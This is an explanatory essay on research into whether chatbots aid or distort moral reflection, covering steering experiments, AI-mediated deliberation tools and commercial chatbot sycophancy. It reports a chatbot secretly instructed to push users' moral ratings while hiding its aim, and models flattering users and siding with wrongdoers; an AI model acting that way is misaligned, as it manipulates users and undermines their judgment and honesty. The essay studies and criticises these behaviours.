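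Views on punishment changed much less. Participants who became more lenient about the teacher's conduct didn't significantly reduce the punishment they thought people like her deserved. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that people may decide on punishment separately. That may be right, but someone who had really come to think the teacher's conduct less wrong would probably also want a milder penalty for her.

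### A questioner with a hidden aim

The chatbot's instructions describe it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and tell it to work largely by asking questions. It was to bring up foreseeable harm or irreversible consequences to make users stricter, and the pressure on the person being judged or the chance of putting things right to make them more lenient. It was also instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing.

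If Ruth told this chatbot that breaking her promise to her father would be terrible, it might ask about her state of mind when she made the promise, so soon after a funeral. If she said that the promise hardly mattered, it might ask what her father had given up because he relied on it. A good Socratic assistant could ask either question. Lara and Deckers relied on the user's final say to protect her from being steered, but the participants in Hong Kong chose every rating themselves and still moved in the direction the chatbot was steering them.

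Participants rated both chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the manipulation, but someone can like a chatbot, find it convincing, and still notice that it keeps making excuses for the manager. It is also unclear what "convincing" means for a chat about cats. Probably few participants guessed the chatbot's instructions, but the researchers could have checked by asking them what they thought it was trying to do.

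### What else could have moved the ratings

Because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, regression to the mean would produce the same pattern as persuasion. Unusually high or low measurements tend to be less extreme the next time. Suppose a participant usually rates the manager's favouritism about a 6, but gives it an 8 on the day of the experiment because she is in a bad mood. Her next rating will probably be lower whatever anyone says to her.

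The steady average for the harmless conversations doesn't rule this out, because it combines scenarios that started high with scenarios that started low, and their movements could cancel out. Teng and colleagues' overall persuasion score has the same problem, because it counts any move in the chatbot's direction as a success in the moral conversations, but rises and falls offset each other in the harmless ones.

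Their supplement has a better test for regression to the mean. It divides the scenarios from the harmless conversations into those with high starting ratings and those with low ones. Five minutes later, neither group's ratings had changed significantly, while the ratings of scenarios people had discussed had. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the immediate change.

The two-week result is much less secure. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings fell significantly for high-rated scenarios that nobody had discussed, probably because people can remember a number they gave five minutes ago but have to judge afresh after two weeks. Over the same period, ratings held steady for the scenarios that the chatbot had made people more lenient about, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But by the follow-up, ratings of the undiscussed scenarios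 may have fallen just as far overall. To settle this, the researchers would have to compare the total change from first rating to follow-up in discussed and undiscussed scenarios that started equally high, and they don't report that comparison.

Even the immediate change may not be due to steering. The second chatbot never mentioned the scenario, so the experiment compares five minutes of steered discussion of the scenario with no discussion of it. Talking about the manager with anyone might bring up considerations on both sides and make an extreme rating more moderate, which is the same direction the chatbot was pushing. A better experiment would add a chatbot that discusses the scenario without a target rating, and would randomize the direction of the push so that some people who started at 8 would hear the case for 9.

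### Contradictory advice about a trolley

An older experiment did vary at random which side ChatGPT argued for. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against, depending on the question's wording and on chance. They then showed each American participant one of these answers with a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path.

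The advice influenced judgments in both versions, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority view. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the rest couldn't correctly identify both the adviser and the advice afterwards.

When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80 percent said yes. Some of them must have been wrong, because the advice was assigned at random and the groups should therefore have given similar answers about what they would have thought without it. Instead, people who had read the case for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway. Participants also expected other people to be more easily swayed than themselves, and 79 percent considered themselves more ethical than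 the others.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's arguments are what persuade people. They ran the experiment in May 2023 with 1,269 people, using the bridge case. Half of the participants saw advice with its argument, and half saw only the recommendation.

| Advice from ChatGPT | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved when advised not to |
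|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The argument made no significant difference, and the results were similar when the advice supposedly came from a human moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant, accept almost any advice to escape them, and find reasons for their choice afterwards. If so, Ruth is especially likely to accept whatever advice she gets on the evening after her father's fall, because she wants the decision to be over.

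This explanation is plausible, but the dilemmas in these experiments were hypothetical, and people may give up a view about an imaginary stranger more easily than a view about their own father. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found across two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, but that some decisions were resistant to it, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were especially afraid of being wrong followed both kinds of advice more, whether or not they trusted AI.

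### Giving in to people and giving in to a machine

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people will go along with a group that is unanimously and obviously wrong. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues at the Russian bank Sberbank adapted his method to moral dilemmas, with 165 participants. Some joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers, which were meant to go against common moral opinion. Others heard such answers, with or without a sentence or two of justification, from an "AI" that was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. A control group answered with no outside influence.

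Venerina and colleagues report that the AI giving reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did, and more than the AI giving only verdicts. Their conformity scores should be read with caution, because they describe these as measuring closeness to answers derived from the control group, and the scripted answers were supposed to contradict those answers.

The finding about reasons also conflicts with the trolley experiments, where a recommendation without reasons worked just as well as one with them. Repetition may explain the difference. People may defer to a single strange recommendation but decide that a machine is broken after hearing it give several in a row. In interviews afterwards, several people who had heard the verdicts without reasons said that the AI needed more training.

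Participants answered each dilemma aloud and then wrote their answer on a private form. In the human group, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent for the AI that didn't. Venerina and colleagues infer that people pretended to agree with the group, whereas the AI's reasons changed their minds. The inference about the group is sound, but the one about the AI is weak. The AI was a recording, so people had no disapproval to fear and no reason to say one thing and write another, whether or not it had persuaded them. The answers matched most closely among people whose AI gave no reasons, and the researchers report that those people mostly kept their own opinions.

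The interviews also suggest that people may be less aware of an AI's influence than of a group's. People who gave in to the group often knew it, and described anxiety or fear of judgment. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons admitted that they contained a kind of hint, but still felt that the decision was entirely their own. People who give in to a group can later return to their private opinion, but someone who has absorbed an AI's reasons may no longer have a separate one. A few interviews can't establish how common this is.

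### Giving money and eating meat

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by donations of real money, which cost people something, unlike ratings of a scenario. Participants talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser, or with an AI about an unrelated topic. Claude had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, talking with Claude raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking with a canvasser raised it by about 7p.

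When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect. The AI had evidently changed what people did on the day they talked to it, but there is no sign that it changed how much they cared about children abroad. In separate experiments in the same paper, some change in political attitudes lasted longer, but it shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Two weeks is therefore a short time over which to test whether a moral view has changed permanently.

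AI can also raise donations without a conversation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants. They showed participants short charity appeals in the style of social media posts and let them divide a ten-cent bonus. Appeals by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than appeals by people. The human writers were students and academics in behavioural science in one experiment and ordinary Americans in the other, so the comparison is weak evidence of how GPT-4.5 would do against professional fundraisers.

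In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025), 101 people talked briefly with ChatGPT. Afterwards they were less committed to eating meat and believed less strongly that it is necessary or natural, but they found it just as normal and nice as before. This suggests that the conversation worked mainly on claims that evidence can challenge, which don't include how good meat tastes. The study compared people's attitudes before and after the conversation but did not track what they later ate.

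### An AI with no verdict to defend

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, come closest to testing moral discussion with an AI that has no conclusion to promote. They asked 217 students whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians, or treat all lives equally by choosing at random. The students then discussed the question by text for ten minutes in groups of three. Some groups were all human, while in others GPT-5 secretly played the third student, either as a supportive partner who looked for consensus or as a contrarian who questioned whatever the others said. Fewer than three in ten of the students who had talked to an AI detected it.

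About a fifth of the students changed their choice after the discussion. The estimated rates were 30 percent with the contrarian AI, 21 percent with the supportive one and 17 percent in the all-human groups. These differences weren't statistically significant, but the estimates are so imprecise that the study could easily have missed a real difference. The plausible range for the contrarian AI was 15 to 51 percent.

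The supportive AI did improve the discussion. In those groups, students backed or qualified 86 percent of their claims on average, compared with 76 percent in the all-human groups. A student might say, for example, that the car should protect pedestrians because they never agreed to the risk, not just that it should protect them. But when students wrote down their reasons on their own afterwards, those who had talked to an AI didn't give reliably more complex justifications than those who hadn't.

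Discussions with either AI character also stayed closer to the same few moral themes than those in human groups did. Jin and colleagues describe this as better focus, but warn that it can also mean a group has settled too early.

### When is a changed view a considered one?

Parents, friends and novels often change people's moral views, so an outside influence alone doesn't make a new view suspect. The view is more likely to be a considered judgment if the person knows what influenced her, can give her own reasons for it, has heard the other side, and still holds it some time later.

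Someone who knows that a chatbot has influenced her moral judgment can allow for that influence. A useful test is whether she would now hold the opposite view if someone had reversed the chatbot's instructions. In the trolley experiments, many people apparently would have, which suggests that their judgments depended more on which answer they happened to read than on the details of the dilemma.

Asking people to state their reasons is a weaker test than asking them to apply those reasons to a new case, because people can invent reasons for a choice they have already made. For example, if a participant excuses the manager because his family was pressing him, the researchers could ask whether she would also excuse a judge who took a friend's case under the same pressure. If she wouldn't, she has to find a relevant difference between the cases or revise one of her judgments, as in the method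 of reflective equilibrium.

The easiest condition to add to an experiment would be a second conversation in which participants hear the other side, much as the researchers corrected misleading conversations about conspiracy theories. If someone changes her moral judgment after each conversation, she hasn't settled on a view. But a stable judgment isn't necessarily well considered, since many prejudices last a lifetime. A thoughtful person may also change her mind again next month for a good reason.

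| Experiment | Awareness of the influence | Own reasons | Other side | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Only likability and convincingness | No | No | Two weeks |
| Krügel and colleagues, first experiment | Asked what they would have judged without advice | No | No | No |
| Venerina and colleagues | In interviews with some participants | In the same interviews | No | No |
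| Jin and colleagues | Asked only whether an AI was present | Written before and after | Range of moral themes in the discussion | No |
| Donations to Save the Children | Rated the tactics their partner used | No | No | About four and a half months |

None of these experiments covers all four conditions. The one that examined people's reasons most closely had no follow-up to measure whether their views lasted, and the two with follow-ups didn't examine reasons.

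Teng and colleagues could have learned much more if, at the end, they had told participants about the chatbot's hidden instructions, shown them the conversation again and asked for a final rating. Some people would probably return to their old rating out of annoyance, even if the chatbot had made a good point. But if a participant learned that the chatbot had been instructed to make her more lenient, reread what it had said and still kept her new rating, she would have endorsed the change.

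## An AI that asks questions before a group discussion

The AI Reflector asks questions without trying to move people towards a particular view, unlike the chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment, which used questions to move people towards a rating they didn't know about. Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and MIT, had people talk to the Reflector for seven minutes before discussing a government policy with two strangers. No AI took part in the discussion, so any improvement in it had to come from people being better prepared.

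### Deliberation within

The idea behind the tool goes back to at least 2000, when the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that an important part of democratic deliberation happens inside a person's head, as she weighs new information and imagines how things look to someone else. He called this "deliberation within". Goodin and Niemeyer later found that members of citizens' juries changed their attitudes more while gathering information and reflecting than while formally discussing the question.

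Hélène Landemore and Hugo Mercier are sceptical of solitary reflection because they think people evolved to reason mainly by arguing with each other. Someone thinking alone tends to collect reasons for what she already believes, with nobody there to object. A chatbot could raise some of the missing objections, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether that would be enough.

They also borrowed from a 2013 experiment by Fernbach and colleagues, in which participants who had to explain step by step how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it, and their views became less extreme. Listing reasons for their position didn't have this effect.

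### Seven minutes of preparation

Li and colleagues recruited Americans online and assigned each of them one of three policies: making people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes; letting the police use live facial recognition in public; or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. Everyone read a short, neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes talking to the Reflector, writing answers to reflection questions, or watching an unrelated video. Afterwards, they discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three whose members had all prepared in the same way. A total of 1,173 people in 391 groups finished the study.

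The Reflector runs on Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download. Its prompt tells it to help the user state her view and the main consideration behind it, separate what she knows from what she is assuming, and understand how an opponent might reason. It must not argue for or against the policy, praise her view or try to make her less extreme. It should ask for the reason behind her view only once, then move on to another topic, such as how the policy would work in practice. It may raise one opposing consideration, but not several, because several might make her defensive. If she asks for a fact, it suggests a search she could do herself.

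The people who reflected in writing answered the same three questions. The Reflector's users also saw them, so the main difference was that the Reflector could respond to what its users wrote.

One participant leaned towards the Medicaid requirement because they thought people who want government help should contribute to society. The Reflector asked how the requirement would work in practice, and the participant admitted having no idea. When the participant later said that health produces wealth, the Reflector asked how that fitted with the view that people should contribute in return for help. The participant noticed that this was "somewhat circular", since people can't work without being healthy. In the group discussion, the participant still thought the logic was sound but said the policy might be unfair to people too ill to work. Li and colleagues chose this example to show how the tool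 can help, so most conversations were probably less productive.

### Scoring a discussion

Li and colleagues compared the discussions using the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists introduced in 2003 in *Measuring Political Deliberation* and illustrated with a debate in the House of Commons. The index is based on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people should settle public questions by giving each other reasons. Li and colleagues replaced its measure of participation, which was designed for parliaments, with a measure of engagement better suited to online chat.

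| Dimension | Scores | What earns the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0–1 | Responding to what others have argued |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | Giving at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | Appealing to the common good or to the needs of the worst off |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | Saying something positive about the people affected |
| Respect for demands | 0–2 | Saying something positive about another person's proposal |
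| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | Acknowledging an opposing argument and valuing it |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | Seeking common ground on the policy under discussion |

A message that says only "I'm against it" scores low, but it gets one point for respect for groups and one for respect for demands because it insults nobody. One participant wrote that facial recognition has advantages but that live scanning catches too many people, and suggested that the police search recordings with a warrant after a crime. That message scores on several dimensions. Gemma scored each relevant message three times, and a group's result was the average of its messages' totals.

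The index can show that one discussion was better than another by these standards, but not whether either was good. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have never agreed on which scores count as high or low quality.

### What the Reflector changed

The table gives the differences between conditions as effect sizes (Cohen's d).

| Comparison | All groups | Groups with disagreement | Groups without |
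|---|---|---|---|
| Reflector against video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Reflector against written reflection | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Written reflection against video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

An effect of 0.31 means that about 62 percent of the Reflector groups scored above the median group that had watched the video. Written reflection made no detectable difference, although it used the same questions. These results support Landemore and Mercier's doubts about thinking alone, but also suggest that a brief conversation can overcome the problem.

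The advantage over written reflection is less certain than the advantage over the video. When Li and colleagues gave each group member equal weight instead of each message, the advantage over written reflection fell just short of statistical significance. It is also unclear which part of the discussion improved. Reflector groups justified their views significantly better than the written-reflection groups, but that was one of 21 comparisons on the separate dimensions, and they did not score significantly better than the video groups on any dimension.

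The Reflector's benefit seems to be concentrated in groups whose members disagreed beforehand, which makes sense because imagining an opponent's reasons is less useful when everyone already agrees. The divided groups gained 0.27 points. But only 88 groups had no disagreement, so the effect on them is uncertain, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.27 points to a gain of 0.32. The Reflector might therefore help both kinds of group about equally.

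After the seven minutes, Reflector users reported slightly more empathy for people on the other side (d = 0.15) and a better understanding of their reasons (d = 0.17) than people who had reflected in writing. They didn't report significantly more empathy than people who had watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, most differences between the conditions had disappeared, perhaps because people learn much the same thing by talking to real opponents.

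The Reflector also affected when people changed their minds. During the seven minutes, 30 percent of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 percent of those who wrote and 17 percent of those who watched the video. The video group then changed more during the discussion, and by the end the average change was almost the same in all three conditions, as was the direction. This is good evidence that the Reflector didn't push everyone the same way on these policies, but it could still have steered some people in opposite directions, because those effects would cancel out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even a carefully neutral AI might steer people unintentionally.

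The written questions did better than the Reflector at one of its tasks, getting people to recognize what they didn't know. About 42 percent of the people who reflected in writing admitted that they didn't know enough about the policy, compared with 22 percent of Reflector users. The form asked everyone what they didn't know, while the Reflector chose when to raise the subject. One person from the written-reflection condition told the group, "I suppose I should actually read the law." Psychologists who study wisdom would probably approve of such admissions, but the index has no dimension that rewards them, and people who made them scored slightly lower on justification.

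### The same model as coach and judge

Gemma ran the reflection conversations and scored the discussions. People who have just talked to Gemma for seven minutes may pick up some of its habits, such as conceding a point before disagreeing. Some of that would count as real improvement, because acknowledging the other side is part of what the index measures. But if Gemma also gives higher scores to phrasing like its own, it would overrate the groups that had talked to it beforehand.

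Li and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score all 10,486 messages again. The two models' group averages were closely correlated (0.88), so the scores are unlikely to be peculiar to one model. But Gemini is also a Google model and may share Gemma's biases. The further checks on the main result changed the weighting and the statistical controls but still used Gemma's scores.

People also scored 108 of the messages, with three people reading each one. Their total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, so the index as a whole measures something that people also recognise. But the human and Gemma totals were within a point of each other for only about half of the messages, and their scores for respect for groups were almost uncorrelated.

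The human check can't show whether Gemma's scores were biased towards the Reflector groups, because it included only 36 messages from each condition and the advantage over the video was less than a quarter of a point. The advantage would be more convincing if people who didn't know how each group had prepared scored a few hundred whole discussions and found the same difference.

### Better talk and better conclusions

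Even a perfect judge would measure how people talked, not how good their decisions were. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026), which tests automatic versions of the index, repeats its inventors' four requirements for such a measure: it should rest on a theory, use observable behaviour, apply in different settings and give consistent results. None of these requires groups with high scores to reach better decisions.

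*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) used a similar automatic measure to score discussions in which every participant was a language model. These discussions averaged 2.94, close to the 2.98 for real citizens at Europolis, a European deliberation event. The models gave reasons and were polite, so they scored well even though none of them would have to live under the policy.

Discussion brought people's opinions closer together in Li and colleagues' experiment. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points on the seven-point scale in groups that had used the Reflector, 0.45 in those that had reflected in writing and 0.37 in those that had watched the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the Reflector may prepare people to reach deeper consensus, but people can also converge because one of them is confident or because they are tired of arguing. Groups that agreed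 from the start became more extreme in all three conditions, and the Reflector didn't significantly reduce this.

The experiment took about half an hour and had no follow-up, so nobody knows whether using the Reflector helps people prepare better for their next argument when they don't have it. Everyone in a group also prepared the same way, which would be unusual at a public meeting. Li and colleagues hope that one well-prepared person would raise the standard for the others, but they haven't tested this yet.

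The experiment also had no directive chatbot for comparison. A program that gave people the best arguments on both sides might have improved the discussions just as much. The Reflector did some of this, for example by telling an opponent of facial recognition that supporters might consider it a necessary trade-off for public safety. Still, the evidence for this questioning tool is much better than the evidence for the earlier Socratic designs, which nobody had tested with real users in this way.

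### A machine that writes the group's statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an earlier Google DeepMind system that mediates between people who never talk to each other directly. The system takes over a part of the discussion that the Reflector leaves to people.

Up to five people each spend five minutes writing their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 group statements. A smaller model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions in a simulated election to pick several winners. The members rank the winning drafts and write criticisms of the one that comes first. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the members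 vote again.

The voting rule favours compromises. Suppose five people rank three drafts, which propose raising the minimum wage now, raising it gradually, and leaving it alone. Two people rank them in that order, and two in the reverse order. The fifth puts the gradual rise first and the immediate rise second. The gradual rise is only one person's first choice, but it wins because it beats either alternative by three votes to two.

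Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. That is a modest lead, and the mediators weren't professionals, though they had some training and were promised a bonus. The machine took seconds rather than the several minutes the mediators needed.

Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares of people on each side, rose by about eight percentage points. It didn't rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Mediation in general, whether by an AI or a person, may explain the increase, because opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

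Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine ignored minorities. Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the one revised after criticism. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for an easier asylum policy rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no experts and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group's shared mistake can end up in a well-written statement.

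If Ruth and her brother used the Reflector, each would talk to it alone, then phone the other and try to put their view into words. With the Habermas Machine, each would type a paragraph about their father, and the machine would write a statement they could both accept. They could criticise it and vote on it without speaking to each other. The Reflector prepares people to deliberate, while the Habermas Machine does part of the deliberating, although its users still supply the opinions and can object to the result. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text, probably because some had learned something, though others may just have found it better written.

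### Since the Habermas Machine

Critics have questioned whether a machine should aim for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never meant deliberation to be a search for consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work things out by talking. The 2024 paper had replied to a similar worry that a group statement can record a disagreement. It can, but the machine chooses statements that it predicts people will like, which does little to preserve a disagreement that most members would rather not read about.

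The results for groups of five may not hold for a group as large as a city. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time on each of two questions, and every model covered minority opinions less well than the rest. The models wrote ordinary summaries without simulated elections, so this finding doesn't contradict the small-group results.

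*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing large groups into smaller ones. A thousand residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would combine the tables' statements ten at a time, then combine the results. Residents could inspect the statements at each level, which would be easier than checking a single statement drawn from 1,000 opinions, some of which the AI might have invented.

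People may also dislike having an AI speak for them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this in groups with senior and junior members. When an AI reworded the juniors' private messages and posted them alongside its own counterarguments, the juniors wrote more, but felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. In interviews, they said they felt less ownership of the reworded messages. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, they were more satisfied and felt less marginalised.

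Whoever writes a go-between's prompt could also use it to change opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain users' posts. It found that the explanations of posts about abortion slanted towards the pro-life side, and traced this to one part of X's prompt. The Reflector has the same vulnerability, since changing a few sentences of its prompt could turn it into the Hong Kong chatbot. Li and colleagues published the Reflector's full prompt and want similar tools to be equally open.

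Tessler and colleagues also recognise that people who communicate only through a machine may not build the trust they need to carry out what they agree on. They suggest that an AI could coach people individually before a group meets, helping them learn about the topic and put their views into words, which is close to what the Reflector does. They warn that an AI coach that builds rapport with people is also well placed to manipulate them.

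More recent projects take opposite approaches. *Agora* (2026) presents a tool that teaches people to find consensus instead of writing it for them. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the remaining obstacle is human attention, since people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate for them. This would save a lot of time, but people who send a representative would never have to answer an opponent themselves.

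## Commercial chatbots as reflection tools

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), while few will ever use the AI Reflector to prepare for a meeting. Someone in Ruth's position will most likely type her question into a general chatbot that she already uses for recipes and work emails. The companies that make these chatbots want them to do nearly everything, and helping people reflect is a small part of that.

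### What people ask

Personal questions make up a small share of the very large number of messages sent to ChatGPT. In 2025 data, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classed 49 percent of messages as "asking" and 11 percent as "expressing", which usually means personal reflection, exploration or play. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 percent, or nearly 50 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

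Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6 percent of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27 percent of these requests, careers for 26, relationships for 12 and personal finance for 11. Ethics and spirituality had their own categories, and neither reached the top four. But Anthropic sorted each conversation by its most prominent topic, so Ruth's would probably have counted as health or relationships, even though her dilemma is about a promise. Moral questions are therefore probably more common than the ethics category suggests. Some people told Claude that they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

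*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* gives a closer view of the rarer conversations, drawing on about 5,400 Reddit posts and their comments from 11 communities devoted to AI companions, mental health, religion and related subjects. One Buddhist with no suitable teacher nearby defended using AI to translate a scripture, and the researchers found more than 20 similar discussions. A Christian worried about turning to ChatGPT more than to God because it helped when prayers seemed to go unanswered. Someone who had been testing religions for logical consistency said ChatGPT had more or less convinced them that Islam contradicts itself, but other users objected that its explanations lacked context.

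Most of the Muslims and Christians in these discussions distrusted chatbots on religious matters. One person complained that chatbots give wrong rulings on what Islam permits and sometimes invent quotations. Another said ChatGPT just reflects what people want to hear. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the people who wrote them. People who join companion communities aren't typical users, so the study is evidence that these uses exist, but not of how common they are.

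Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025), a report on its Copilot chatbot, found that religion and philosophy rank higher among conversation topics in the early hours of the morning. Many people who ask about the meaning of life at that hour are presumably upset, and Rawls did not count judgments made in that state as considered judgments.

### How ratings favour agreement

Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of its chatbot. Ruth, a user, complains to each version that her brother has no right to an opinion because he lives abroad. Version A replies that she is handling everything alone and has every right to be angry. Version B says much the same, then asks what her brother would say if he were reading the conversation.

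The company gives each version to several thousand users for a week and counts how many press thumbs-up and how many come back. Version A will probably win, because most people enjoy hearing that they are right and find questions tiring. If version B's question helps Ruth, it will be months later, when she and her brother have to agree about selling the house. By then the company will have released version A and started training its successor on new ratings. A company can end up with a chatbot that flatters users without anyone there wanting one, just by measuring what is easy to measure.

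Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Before the launch, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company released it anyway because users in trials had reacted positively. Users then complained about the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

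People did like the answers, as the trials had found. The public noticed the problem because the flattery was crude, and a subtler version might well have stayed in use.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which examines how sycophancy emerges during training, disputes the usual explanation that models learn it from data on what people prefer. But even if a model becomes sycophantic earlier in training, a company that chooses between versions by their ratings has little reason to remove it.

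### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects people. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. Part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases. The models also approved of 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, which included copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

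On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models did so 48 percent more, apparently meaning percentage points, since they present this as a difference from the human figure. That would put the models at about 87 percent.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people whose model endorsed them ended about one point more certain that they were right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments that used imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent of those the model had endorsed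 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

Participants rated answers from the models that endorsed them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted those models more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use them again. They often called these models "objective" or "fair". Knowing that the advice came from an AI lowered people's opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence. Replacing a warm tone with a neutral one didn't reduce its influence either. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which a good questioning tool would ask about early.

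The experiments compare approval with disapproval and have no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So it isn't clear how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who became readier to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants answered straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show who later made up. The finding about preferences is more secure, because companies also judge their products by immediate reactions.

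*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring about the consequences of sycophancy. The chatbots built for the study were more sycophantic than any commercial model tested, yet they did not polarise participants' choices. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, since a person can feel surer of herself without changing her choice. The paper also confirms that sycophancy is widespread. Every commercial model tested gave more considerations for the user's view than against it, and sycophancy showed no significant upward or downward trend among models released since 2024.

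### Whether later models flatter less

Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude in spring 2026. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. When people pushed back, the rate was 18 percent, twice the rate without pushback. People pushed back most often when discussing relationships.

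Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial training conversations about relationships. Claude produced two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. To test the result, Anthropic had the new model continue real conversations in which an earlier model had flattered the user. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one case, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy but noted that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

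This is good evidence that a company can reduce sycophancy if it tries, but Anthropic admits it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Both the first measurement and the grading also relied on Claude models. Anthropic has continued to publish scores. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and the newer Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 in Anthropic's automated audit, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

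Other models haven't improved as steadily. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found that average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0, slightly above where it started.

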